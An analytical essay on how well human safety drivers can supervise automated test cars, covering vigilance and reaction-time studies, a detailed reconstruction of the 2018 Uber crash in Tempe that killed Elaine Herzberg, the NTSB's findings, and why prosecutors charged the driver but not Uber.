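This result casts doubt on the assumptions that a safety driver who looks ahead has done her job and that a late reaction means she was not looking. But most of the drivers avoided the object, and a garbage bag is a less alarming sight than a person.

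Lee and colleagues at the University of Leeds found a milder form of the same delay with pedestrians. Their 48 participants travelled through a simulated town at 30 miles an hour, by day and by night, sometimes driving manually and sometimes supervising a hands-off Level 2 system. About once a minute, a pedestrian or an oncoming car did something dangerous or potentially dangerous, and the participants' own car gave no alert.

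The participants looked at the hazards that required a response about equally early in both modes, but they acted later when the car was driving. When a pedestrian crossed from the left, manual drivers began to brake or steer 0.58 seconds before the crossing started, on average, and supervisors 0.39 seconds after. At that speed, a car travels 13 metres in the nearly one-second gap. The gap was about 0.6 seconds for a pedestrian from the right and just over a second for an oncoming car. Supervisors were also less likely to react to pedestrians who walked towards the road and then stopped.

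Boredom is a poor explanation for the delay, because each drive lasted only nine minutes and was full of incidents. The participants also had no reason to rely on the software to brake, since the researchers had told them it could not detect hazards. A safety driver's software usually does brake for pedestrians, so her delay could well be longer.

Lee and colleagues mention another experiment, by Hussain and colleagues, in which people reacted faster to unannounced failures if they kept their hands on the wheel. That supports the common practice of teaching safety drivers to keep their hands close to it, but this only shortens the movement, and drivers still have to recognize when to make it.

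### From motorists to professionals

Most of these participants were ordinary motorists. An employed safety driver should have an advantage over them because her employer selects and trains her, watching is her whole job, and she has probably seen the software fail. Zhang and colleagues found that people take back control a full second faster the second time, which suggests that even a little experience matters.

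The best measurements of professionals come from Dixit and colleagues, who analysed the reports that companies filed with California. After a system failure, test drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to take control at Google (165 cases) and 0.84 seconds at Mercedes-Benz (487 cases). Google's drivers responded to alerts just as quickly despite having far less practice and far more reason to relax, since Google reported roughly one disengagement per 900 miles and Mercedes-Benz reported nearly one per mile.

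Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times rose as the test miles accumulated, and suggested that growing trust in the software was the reason. A larger limitation is that reaction time was measured from the moment the car alerted the driver. The figure shows how fast a professional responds to an alarm, but leaves out the time she needs to notice a danger that the software has missed, when there may be no alarm.

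Training can help drivers notice failures, up to a point. In *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, DeGuzman (2019) taught 16 people to recognise situations in which an automated system would predictably fail. They changed how they monitored the road before such failures, and took over sooner than they did when a failure was unpredictable, such as a mechanical fault or algorithm error. The sample is small, but the distinction matters for test cars because a company can teach its drivers only about the weaknesses it knows of, and it runs road tests partly to discover others.

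Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers for *Work with AI and Work for AI*. The drivers described learning on the job how to cope with defective algorithms and adjusting their perceptions of the vehicle as they worked with it. Interviews cannot show how often attention fails, but they suggest that Victor's 28 percent may be too high for safety drivers who see immature software make mistakes every day. As the mistakes become rarer, their expectations will come to resemble those of the drivers on Volvo's track.

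Being a professional does little to prevent fatigue. Favaro and colleagues cite research that recorded microsleeps, or sleep lasting a few seconds, in airline pilots, who have much more training than any safety driver. A test shift can also last much longer than the 30 or 40 minutes of a typical experiment, often on a route the driver knows well. It seems reasonable to expect professionals to respond to an alarm faster than motorists and to be better at spotting familiar errors, but there is much less reason to think they can stay alert for hours when nothing happens.

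### What helps

Besides telling drivers to concentrate, companies can use cameras that detect when a driver looks away and trigger a reminder. Victor's results show that reminders do keep people's eyes on the road. This removes the most dangerous kind of inattention, though it does little to help a driver who is looking at a hazard and expects the car to deal with it. A person or system must also act on what the cameras record, since some of Google's employees slept even though they knew they were on camera.

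de Winter, who also worked on the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, thinks that humans are probably inadequate supervisors of today's driving automation. He and his colleagues tested an alternative with 91 participants in a simulator. The human drives, an eye-tracking camera watches her, and the computer takes control only if she is distracted. This may suit a private car, but it is no use to a company that needs to find out how its software drives.

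Waymo combines many smaller measures. Favaro and colleagues list 20 under five headings: continued education, awareness and reporting, real-time vigilance assessment, supplemental engagement and adaptive scheduling. Supplemental engagement gives the driver an extra task to keep her mentally active. This has to be done carefully, because a competing task is also one of the conditions for complacency. Waymo bases its confidence in the programme on more than ten years of road testing, but it is assessing its own methods.

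A second operator can make watching the road a shared, spoken task. In *Death By Uber 1*, the human-factors consultant Marc Green explains how this worked at Uber before it moved to lone operators. The person at the wheel called out obstacles and signs, and the passenger checked on a laptop that the software had detected them. The first therefore had to keep searching the road, and the second would presumably have noticed if the first stopped. The evidence that this prevents crashes is thin. Green relays a Wired report that at least one Uber supervisor wanted the passengers back after cars with one occupant often returned damaged, but this is an anecdote, with no damage rate for two-person cars to compare it with. Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives another reason for caution, finding that teams, like individuals, can defer too readily to an automated aid.

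There is better evidence for keeping stints of supervision short. Rest periods worked in Mackworth's experiments, and Google's staff behaved much better in sessions under 15 minutes. Fifteen-minute shifts are impractical for a test fleet, but a company can rotate drivers between supervising and other work, including ordinary manual driving.

The record of supervised fleets is the strongest evidence that the job is possible. Google's cars drove 424,331 autonomous miles in California in the period that Dixit and colleagues studied. The company reported 69 occasions when the test driver had to take over for safety without an alarm. It simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and concluded that 13 of these would have ended in a collision. So its drivers prevented roughly one collision every 33,000 miles. Its cars had nine accidents in that period, mostly minor, and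 were not at fault in any of them.

Larger counts support the same conclusion. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* cites an analysis by Boggs and colleagues of 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes in California's testing programme. But most disengagements are not near misses, so the ratio of disengagements to crashes is weak evidence of how drivers perform in an emergency.

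These fleets also cover too few miles to show how safety drivers compare with ordinary drivers on deaths. Dixit and colleagues give California's rate as one death per 108 million miles. At that rate, the roughly 4.8 million miles that companies drove in the state with a test driver aboard in the year to November 2025 would produce 0.04 deaths. A year with no deaths would be likely even if driving with a test driver aboard were several times more dangerous than ordinary driving.

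### What to expect of an average trained person

Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, which is not quite the same as what the average person does. All the participants in Google's early tests were inattentive, but that does not make it reasonable to sleep behind the wheel. Still, a standard is hard to call reasonable if careful, well-trained people cannot meet it.

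An average trained safety driver can keep her phone out of reach, sit ready to take the controls and respond to an alarm in about a second. She will probably catch most of the car's errors that develop in plain view, especially if she has seen them before. If the car gives no alarm, she will ordinarily take two or three seconds to respond after a hazard appears, and taking somewhat longer does not show that she was careless. If investigators reconstruct a crash using the reaction time of someone who was already driving, some collisions that she could not have prevented will look avoidable.

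A safety driver can't be expected to watch an uneventful road for hours without a lapse, or to notice every lapse. Favaro and colleagues report that vigilance can decline well before a person feels sleepy, and that parts of the brain may enter a sleep-like state while the person is awake. This is a reason to blame a driver less if she drifts off in the ninth hour of a night shift while trying to stay alert, since she often has no warning she could have acted on.

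Deliberate distraction differs from a lapse in attention because the operator could have chosen otherwise. None of this research shows that a trained person cannot refrain from playing a video. Still, deliberate distraction and lapses in attention are hard to separate completely. Favaro and colleagues point out that drowsy drivers naturally look for stimulation and may take up another task to stay awake. The NTSB called the Tempe operator's prolonged visual distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which treats behaviour that looks like a choice as a predictable effect of the job.

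Both descriptions can be accurate. Suppose a fleet's software needs a human 110 times in a year, the number of disengagements Waymo recorded in California in 2019, and its drivers are looking elsewhere 5 percent of the time. If the two are unrelated, five or six of those moments will come when nobody is watching. The company can predict that number without knowing who will be in the seat, and should plan for it. Each driver still decides whether to start a video and how long to watch before looking up. Careful people sometimes lose attention for two seconds while scanning the road, but they don't watch a screen for several minutes, even if many of their colleagues do.

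## Could the Tempe safety driver have prevented the crash?

On 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was working alone for Uber, supervising the software that drove a modified Volvo XC90 on an 11.2-mile test loop through Tempe. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Shortly before 10 p.m., it was heading north on Mill Avenue at close to the 45 mph speed limit when Elaine Herzberg, 49, walked across the road from the left, pushing a bicycle. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

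### From detection to impact

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs and from a camera that faced Vasquez:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
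| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | The software reclassifies her as a bicycle, and then predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | The software reclassifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second without an alert |
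| About 1 | 43 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | The suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the software |
| 0 | 39 | Impact |
| 0.7 after | 37 | Vasquez brakes |

The car lost some speed before the impact mainly because the software was slowing for a planned right turn, not because of Herzberg.

Uber's software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without predicting that she would cross. It predicted an object's path from the object's type and past positions, but it discarded those positions each time it reclassified the object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block, but only if it had continuously classified the person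 as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

The one-second suppression was a precaution against false alarms. Uber had capped the software's braking at 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which braking could increase at 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required exceeding those limits, the software delayed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard. If the danger remained, it braked to the limit only if that would prevent the collision. If the collision could not be prevented that way, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

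Removing the one-second wait would probably not have prevented this crash by itself. At the permitted rate of increase, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained.

### How much time an attentive driver had

Police tests found that the car could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. From 44 miles an hour, it would stop in about 2.1 seconds and 70 feet. The NTSB used two starting points to calculate how long an attentive driver would have had before she needed to brake that hard.

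An attentive driver might have noticed Herzberg at either of two moments. The first is when the car detected her from 350 feet away. Nothing blocked Vasquez's view of her, but the car was finishing a long left-hand curve, and drivers on a curve don't usually look beyond their own lane, so even an attentive driver might have missed her. The second is the end of the curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 243 feet away and Herzberg had just entered the lane next to the car's.

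| Starting point | Distance from impact | Time to start braking, according to the NTSB | Time to start braking, calculated from distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detection | 350 feet | 3.5 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| End of the curve | 243 feet | 1.9 seconds | 2.6 seconds |

The NTSB's figures are close to the result of subtracting the 2.1-second stopping time from the time left before impact. That subtraction understates the time the driver had to react, because the time left before impact is based on a car that never braked hard, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. It takes about 2.1 seconds to cover its last 70 feet, compared with 1.1 seconds at full speed.

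The distance calculation avoids this problem. A driver at distance *D* from Herzberg, travelling at speed *v* and able to brake at rate *a*, has (*D* − *v*²/(2*a*))/*v* seconds before she must brake. At the end of the curve the car was travelling at 44.8 miles an hour, or 65.7 feet per second, and needed 73 feet to stop with extreme braking. That left 170 feet before the driver had to brake, which the car would cover in 2.6 seconds. With firm but less extreme braking, at 7 metres per second squared, she would have had 2.3 seconds.

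The choice of method matters because real reaction times fall between the two results. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, people supervising Level 2 systems took 2.14 seconds on average to respond. If that time is counted from the end of the curve, it is slightly too long for the NTSB's window and just short enough for the other. Even a driver who took three seconds would have hit Herzberg at less than 30 miles an hour instead of 39.

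These figures hold only if a driver would have noticed Herzberg. The car's video shows her only in the last two seconds before the crash, but NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour found it much brighter than it looks in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle and similar dark clothes from 637 feet away.

Green objects in *Death By Uber Part 2* that the officer knew what to look for. The police tried to correct for this by multiplying the 637 feet by 0.67, 0.5 and 0.67 again, which gave 143 feet as the distance from which 85 percent of unsuspecting drivers should see a pedestrian clearly. The car would cover that distance in 2.2 seconds, and the police assumed a reaction time of 0.6 to 1.25 seconds, so they concluded that the crash was avoidable. But the car needed 70 of those 143 feet to stop, which leaves about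 1.1 seconds to react. Some normal drivers would therefore not have stopped in time, since the police's own range of reaction times goes up to 1.25 seconds.

Green also applies the police's corrections to the NTSB's figure of 350 feet and gets about 79 feet, which would leave almost no time to react. This calculation is unconvincing because 350 feet is how far the car was from Herzberg when its radar first detected her, not the greatest distance from which a person could have seen her. Green has better arguments. Herzberg wore a dark top, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and she approached from the left, outside the brightest part of the headlights. A pedestrian walking into a car's path also stays at a nearly constant angle from the driver until the last moment, so the driver sees little movement to attract her attention.

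These are good reasons to think that some attentive drivers would have hit Herzberg, and a supervisor who expected the car to brake would have been more likely to do so. They do not establish the much stronger claim in Green's *Death By Uber 4* that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome". The numbers better fit the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Vasquez could probably have prevented Herzberg's death by watching the road.

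### Relying on the car for a warning

An operator who waited for the car to alert her could not have prevented the crash. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. Dixit and colleagues found that professional test drivers take more than 0.8 seconds on average to respond to an alarm.

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first determined a collision was imminent, would also have come too late. The car was then roughly 70 feet away, about the distance it needed to stop, so the driver would have had to brake instantly. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, she would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 miles an hour. A driver watching the road would not have needed the alert, but Uber's software offered almost no protection when the driver was looking elsewhere.

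The Volvo's factory safety systems would have helped much more if Uber had left them on. In simulations that Volvo ran for the NTSB, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. A driver who responded in 0.8 seconds would have started braking with about 1.7 seconds left, which was enough to stop. If the driver did not respond, the car would have started braking by itself 1.4 seconds before impact. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and automatic braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave Herzberg time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 miles an hour.

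Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system's pedestrian protection was also meant for speeds of up to 43 miles an hour, and the car was going slightly faster than that for most of its approach. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with the same model at the same speed. Its car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

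Uber had switched these systems off because they conflicted with its own, but after the crash it resolved the conflict by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which braking command should take priority. It kept the factory systems on when it resumed testing nine months later. Switching them off in Tempe did not make it harder for Vasquez to brake, but it made her inattention much more likely to be fatal.

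### What Vasquez controlled

Vasquez had most of what an overseer needs to prevent a crash. She had a clear view of the road and could have braked, steered or switched off the software at any time. She had finished Uber's three-week training, which covered scanning for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and had since completed the same loop 73 times with the software in control. The NTSB ruled out inexperience and lack of knowledge of the system as factors, and found no evidence of fatigue or impairment.

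The safety driver had shown earlier that evening that she could take over. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert indicated that the software was disengaging. She took the wheel three seconds later, recorded the event on the tablet and switched the software back on.

The safety driver didn't need the software's classification to see a woman crossing the road. Her tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, but it didn't warn her that the software kept changing its classification of something ahead.

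The cabin camera recorded where she was looking. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. In the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those lasted three seconds or more. Her account was playing a television show without interruption from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., according to records from the streaming service.

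The evidence is less certain about what she was looking at, because the camera could not see the phone. It recorded her taking a phone from her backpack before the drive and putting it at the bottom of the console. She told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's logs recorded no interaction then. Green reports a different account from her, that she was only listening to the show and was using another phone to look at Slack, the messaging app Uber's operators used to reach their managers.

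If that account is right, she was trying to do her job, and Uber shares some of the blame for the distraction because it expected operators to read messages while supervising a car. The braking calculation would be the same, since her eyes were off the road either way. The NTSB, however, concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

Vasquez also started streaming the show about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her watching it was not a lapse caused by the evening's drive wearing down her attention. She may have learned from months of uneventful laps that she could get away with it. But she still chose to start the show, and Uber's rules banned phone use at the wheel.

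### What Uber controlled

Vasquez began her training in 2017 as the second person in the car, and Uber switched her to working alone that October. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one, who now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. A colleague might not have spotted Herzberg in time, but Vasquez probably would not have looked down 23 times in three minutes with someone sitting next to her.

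Uber could also have monitored its operators through the cameras it had installed in the cabins, but its supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber still identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and the real number was probably higher because it checked so rarely. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy made phone use while operating a vehicle grounds for dismissal.

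The strongest evidence against Uber is that it knew its rule was not working and did not start checking regularly. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had never reprimanded her, and it gave her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. If she had behaved the same way on earlier shifts, a supervisor could have found out by watching a few minutes of video.

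The danger was also familiar. Uber's fleet had driven this loop about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained operators to expect them but had not designed its software to include crossing mid-block among a pedestrian's possible goals. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, but Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also did that job.

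Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it limited itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. The NTSB lists many other changes:

- A second operator returned to the car, and Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two.
- A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to her supervisor.
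- Operators had to sign separate phone and disciplinary policies, which Uber had previously included in a general booklet.
- The software no longer delayed emergency braking, and it would brake hard even if it could only reduce the severity of a crash.
- The software kept an object's history when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.
- Uber set up an independent safety department and hired experienced people to run it.

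Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. The result is weak evidence about how the software would handle other surprises, because Uber's engineers already knew which situation it would face.

Uber could have kept the second operator and watched more of the video without new engineering, since it had used two-person crews until a few months before the crash and the cameras were already in the cars. Some of the other changes did require new engineering, and a company can improve its safety without having been careless before.

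Despite these failures, Vasquez was able to brake and knew she was supposed to watch the road. The failures made it more likely that she would be distracted, that nobody would notice, and that a pedestrian would die as a result. They therefore reduce her share of the blame without removing it, and they are grounds for blaming Uber regardless of what she did.

### Complacency and probable cause

The NTSB determined that the "probable cause" of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It added that Herzberg, whose blood contained methamphetamine, had crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transportation department had not overseen testing adequately. Arizona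 did not require companies that tested with an operator in the car to submit a safety plan or even an application.

But the NTSB also considered the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. If Uber's test programme predictably produced distracted operators, it seems odd to treat the operator's distraction, rather than the programme, as the cause of the crash.

Green calls this a contradiction. He suspects that the board followed an old convention in transport safety that treats the event closest to the accident as the probable cause and earlier ones as contributing factors. But he points out that Herzberg's step into the car's path and the software's failure to predict it were just as close to the impact. The board listed Herzberg's crossing only as a contributing factor and left the software's failure out of its statement of probable cause. He thinks familiar biases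 help explain the choice, including the tendency to attribute people's actions to their character rather than their situation.

He also argues that "complacency" explains little, because investigators reason in a circle if they infer complacency from a crash and then say it caused the crash. This warning is fair, but it applies poorly to Tempe, where the camera recorded the safety driver's inattention and investigators did not have to infer it from the crash.

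The NTSB's contradiction is less clear than Green suggests, because one event can cause another and also have causes of its own. Perhaps Vasquez looked away because the car had been reliable, and Herzberg died because nobody was looking. The NTSB can consistently assert both. It also described Vasquez's 26.5-second look on the previous lap as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction", which is hard to reconcile with Green's view that her behaviour was inevitable. The NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to regulators, a motor-vehicle association and Uber, which suggests the board did not think the remedy was a better driver.

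Green's complaint about the ranking is more persuasive. The NTSB had included overreliance on automation in the probable cause of two earlier crashes of cars with driver assistance, in Williston, Florida, and Culver City, California. In its probable cause for the Tempe crash, it mentioned only the phone. Naming both Vasquez's distraction and Uber's reliance on a single, unmonitored operator as causes would have matched its findings better.

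Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, came close to doing so in a statement attached to the NTSB report. He asked why anyone would look at a phone so often in a moving test car, and answered that 73 successful trips had made the driver complacent. Green quotes that passage as if the whole board had written it. Landsberg also applied the word "complacency" to Uber, which had removed the second operator because everything seemed to be going well.

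The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident to help prevent others, and its finding is not a verdict. In American criminal law, "probable cause" means reasonable grounds for an arrest or a charge. NTSB investigations have no opposing sides. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transportation department were formal parties to this one, and Uber and Volvo supplied data and simulations. Investigators interviewed Vasquez, but she was not a party. This procedure may work well for identifying hazards, but it lacks the protections that a defendant has in court.

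The NTSB does not assign fault, but SiliconANGLE's *NTSB report into fatal Uber crash lays blame with safety driver* (2019) reported that the board had found the safety driver "primarily at fault".

Federal law bars NTSB reports from civil suits for damages. Herzberg's family therefore could not have shown a jury the board's conclusions about Uber's safety culture, and Uber could not have used the board's conclusions about Vasquez's phone. Either side could still have sought the underlying evidence, such as the video, the phone records and the car's logs. The prohibition does not mention criminal cases, and Arizona prosecutors later charged Vasquez but not Uber.

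## Why was the Uber driver prosecuted and not the company?

The prosecutor who cleared Uber of criminal liability gave no reasons. The office that charged Vasquez settled her case before trial, so no court compared the driver's conduct with the company's. Any explanation must rely on Arizona's criminal code, the evidence prosecutors had, and what they said about Vasquez.

### The decision to clear Uber

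Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose county attorney, Bill Montgomery, would normally have decided whether to bring charges. But his office had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, according to the law firm Jones Day's note *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash*. To avoid a conflict of interest, his office passed the case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County.

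In a letter to Montgomery dated 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote that her office had reviewed all the evidence and found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She did not name a statute, discuss the evidence or mention any individual manager.

Polk reasoned that clearing Uber removed Maricopa's conflict of interest, so she sent the case back there for a decision about other charges. Her reasoning is questionable because Vasquez's defense was likely to blame Uber, and an office that had worked with the company would then have to argue about how much Uber's failures mattered. There is no evidence that the relationship influenced the later charge, and by then Allister Adel had replaced Montgomery as county attorney.

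Polk also thought the video probably did not show the collision accurately. She recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" that night. She cleared the company while she still considered the evidence about the driver incomplete. If the expert had found that an attentive driver could not have seen Herzberg in time, Uber's software and the company's decision to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking would have mattered more.

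The decision not to prosecute Uber came before the NTSB found that Vasquez's inattention was the probable cause of the crash. *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (Meyer, 2019) reported the decision in March 2019. The NTSB adopted its final report on 19 November 2019, more than eight months after Polk's letter. News stories often mention the decision and the finding together. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2023) puts them in consecutive sentences, which could give the impression that one led to the other.

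Polk could have known about the NTSB's earlier factual findings, including that Uber had disabled the factory braking, but not its conclusions about the cause of the crash or Uber's safety culture. Because her decision was not an acquittal, prosecutors could have reconsidered charging Uber once the full report came out.

### The charge against Vasquez

In August 2020, Maricopa prosecutors took the case to a grand jury, which indicted Vasquez on one count of negligent homicide. She pleaded not guilty, and KJZZ's *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death* (2020) reported that she would be released with ankle monitoring. Because prosecutors alleged that she had used a dangerous instrument, she faced four to eight years in prison, according to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022).

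Under Arizona's criminal code, negligent homicide means causing a death through criminal negligence, which requires a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take in the situation. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Vasquez realised she was putting anyone in danger.

In a statement quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death*, County Attorney Adel explained the charge by saying that people who get behind the wheel have a responsibility to control the car safely and lawfully. She did not address whether supervising software is different from driving.

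Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, told Streetsblog USA that charging the driver did not vindicate Uber. In his view, the driver was wrong to assume the software would be vigilant, as were its designers to assume the driver would be. He also said that prosecutors find it easier to use criminal law against an individual than against a system of corporate decisions. This is a plausible explanation for the Arizona prosecution, although the prosecutors did not give it.

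### The motion to return to the grand jury

A grand jury hears from the prosecutor and decides whether there are reasonable grounds for a charge. The defence normally cannot challenge witnesses there, so Arizona prosecutors must themselves present any "clearly exculpatory" evidence, meaning evidence strong enough to deter the grand jury from finding probable cause. *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, filed in 2021 by Vasquez's lawyers, Marci Kratter and Albert Morrison, accused prosecutors of breaking this rule and asked the court to send the case back.

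They argued that the grand jury should have compared Vasquez with another person monitoring an automated car, rather than with someone driving an ordinary one. The definition of criminal negligence supports their argument, since it refers to what a reasonable person would do in the situation. People supervising automation tend to react later than drivers do, even when they are watching the road.

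The evidence that the grand jury used the wrong comparison is weaker. Kratter and Morrison quote the police witness, Detective Kasey Marsland, as saying he was mostly concerned with what "we expect of most people" and had not looked into the available technology. They treat this as an admission that he ignored how automation affects operators, but they note in a footnote that he was talking specifically about Volvo's technology.

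The NTSB had concluded that Vasquez's distraction was a typical effect of monitoring automation, and the lawyers also argued that it therefore could not be a gross deviation from reasonable care. This does not follow, because typical conduct can be unreasonable. But a jury would need to know how hard the job was before deciding what a reasonable operator would do.

Accounts from other Uber operators support both the case against the driver and the case against the company. Adam Caplinger, who worked in Pittsburgh, told Wired that he photographed something at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. His managers then showed him video of him typing on his phone while the car was moving, which he did not remember doing. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber fired for taking a photo in Tempe, said that looking at a phone for several seconds at a time, as Vasquez appeared to, was far worse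 than his own lapse. Both men said they would not have taken the photos if a colleague had been in the car.

#### Two phones

The grand jury heard that Vasquez was watching *The Voice* on her phone. Kratter and Morrison replied that the police had confused two phones. In the cabin video, she placed a black phone near her right knee, and her work phone had a black case. Her personal phone, which had a gold case, was streaming the show on the passenger seat. According to the lawyers, she was only listening to the show, which Uber permitted, and was looking down to read Slack messages from headquarters.

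The forensic records support part of the lawyers' account. Police found the streaming app on the gold phone but not on the black one, and the lawyers say the video shows Vasquez picking up the gold phone from the passenger side after the crash.

But they do not show that she was reading Slack. Kratter and Morrison believe that the forensic software of the time could not detect Slack messages on a phone and so could not have confirmed their explanation. Vasquez had also told the NTSB that she was using the tablet and, according to Wired, that her work phone was on the passenger seat. A jury would have had to decide how much this contradiction damaged her defence.

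#### The detective's calculations

The motion is more persuasive about the reaction time Marsland used. He told the grand jury that he always chose the upper end of the published range, to include as many people as possible. In his report, that range was 0.6 to 1.25 seconds, yet he based his conclusion on 0.5 seconds, which he had estimated from Vasquez's own eye movements.

Both his calculations started from the police estimate that an unsuspecting driver would see Herzberg from 143 feet. If the driver reacted in half a second, the car would have stopped about 43 feet short of her. If the driver took 1.25 seconds, it would have hit her at 12 miles an hour. Kratter and Morrison say he told the grand jury only about the calculation in which the car stopped.

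This was a serious omission because he had told jurors the crash "should have been easily avoided". The omitted information is weaker evidence against the claim that Vasquez's inattention caused the death, since a pedestrian is much more likely to survive an impact at 12 miles an hour than at 39.

The lawyers weaken their argument by citing the NTSB's estimate that an attentive driver would have noticed Herzberg from 243 feet. They claim the detective would have reached a completely different conclusion using this distance, but the extra 100 feet helps the prosecution because it gives the driver more time to react.

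#### Evidence about Uber

Kratter and Morrison also complained that the grand jury never heard about the NTSB's findings or Uber's decision to remove the second operator. Jurors also did not learn of a recorded 48-minute call to police from an Uber technical programme manager. He said that two years before the crash he had proposed ways to prevent inattention, but his superiors had rejected them. He also said that other operators had fallen asleep and that Uber had switched to lone operators without an approved safety assessment. He accepted that Vasquez might be partly to blame but worried that she would be blamed too much.

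The lawyers overstate what the NTSB found when they say that Vasquez's conduct "barely cracked" its top ten concerns. They base this on two findings about her that were ninth and tenth on a list of 19, but the NTSB did not rank its findings by importance. The first finding was about things that played no part in the crash, and the second was that the emergency response was adequate.

Much of the evidence about Uber would support blaming the company without excusing Vasquez, its operator. But Kratter and Morrison say that Uber told operators the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking were always on, when Uber had disabled them. They cite no document for this. If it is true, Vasquez had some reason to think the car would brake if necessary while she looked away, which would make her failure to perceive the risk a smaller deviation from reasonable care.

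#### The prosecution's answer

In reply to a motion by Kratter and Morrison, prosecutors said that Vasquez could present her "alternative account" at trial, and that they did not have to disclose to a grand jury every theory that might help her. Kratter and Morrison (2022) quote part of this reply in *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the new county attorney, Rachel Mitchell.

This is a reasonable account of the grand jury's limited role, but it did not establish which phone Vasquez had been looking at. The lawyers also complained that the prosecutors never offered their own interpretation of the video.

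The judge denied the motion, according to ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash*. After the county attorney's office announced that it would fire another prosecutor, partly for misleading grand juries, Vasquez's lawyers sent a letter asking Mitchell to apply the same standards to their client's prosecution. That prosecutor had no part in the Uber case. Mitchell's office replied that the judge had already ruled on the issues.

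### The guilty plea

On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

Newsday reports that the two sides still disagreed about blame at the hearing. Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that Vasquez's one job was to watch the road. Morrison said that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee, and he asked for six months of unsupervised probation. Mitchell said afterwards that her office considered the sentence appropriate given the mitigating and aggravating factors.

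Arizona defines endangerment as recklessly putting another person at "substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury". Recklessness is a more blameworthy state of mind than criminal negligence, but endangerment does not require anyone to be hurt. Vasquez therefore admitted recklessness without admitting that she caused Herzberg's death.

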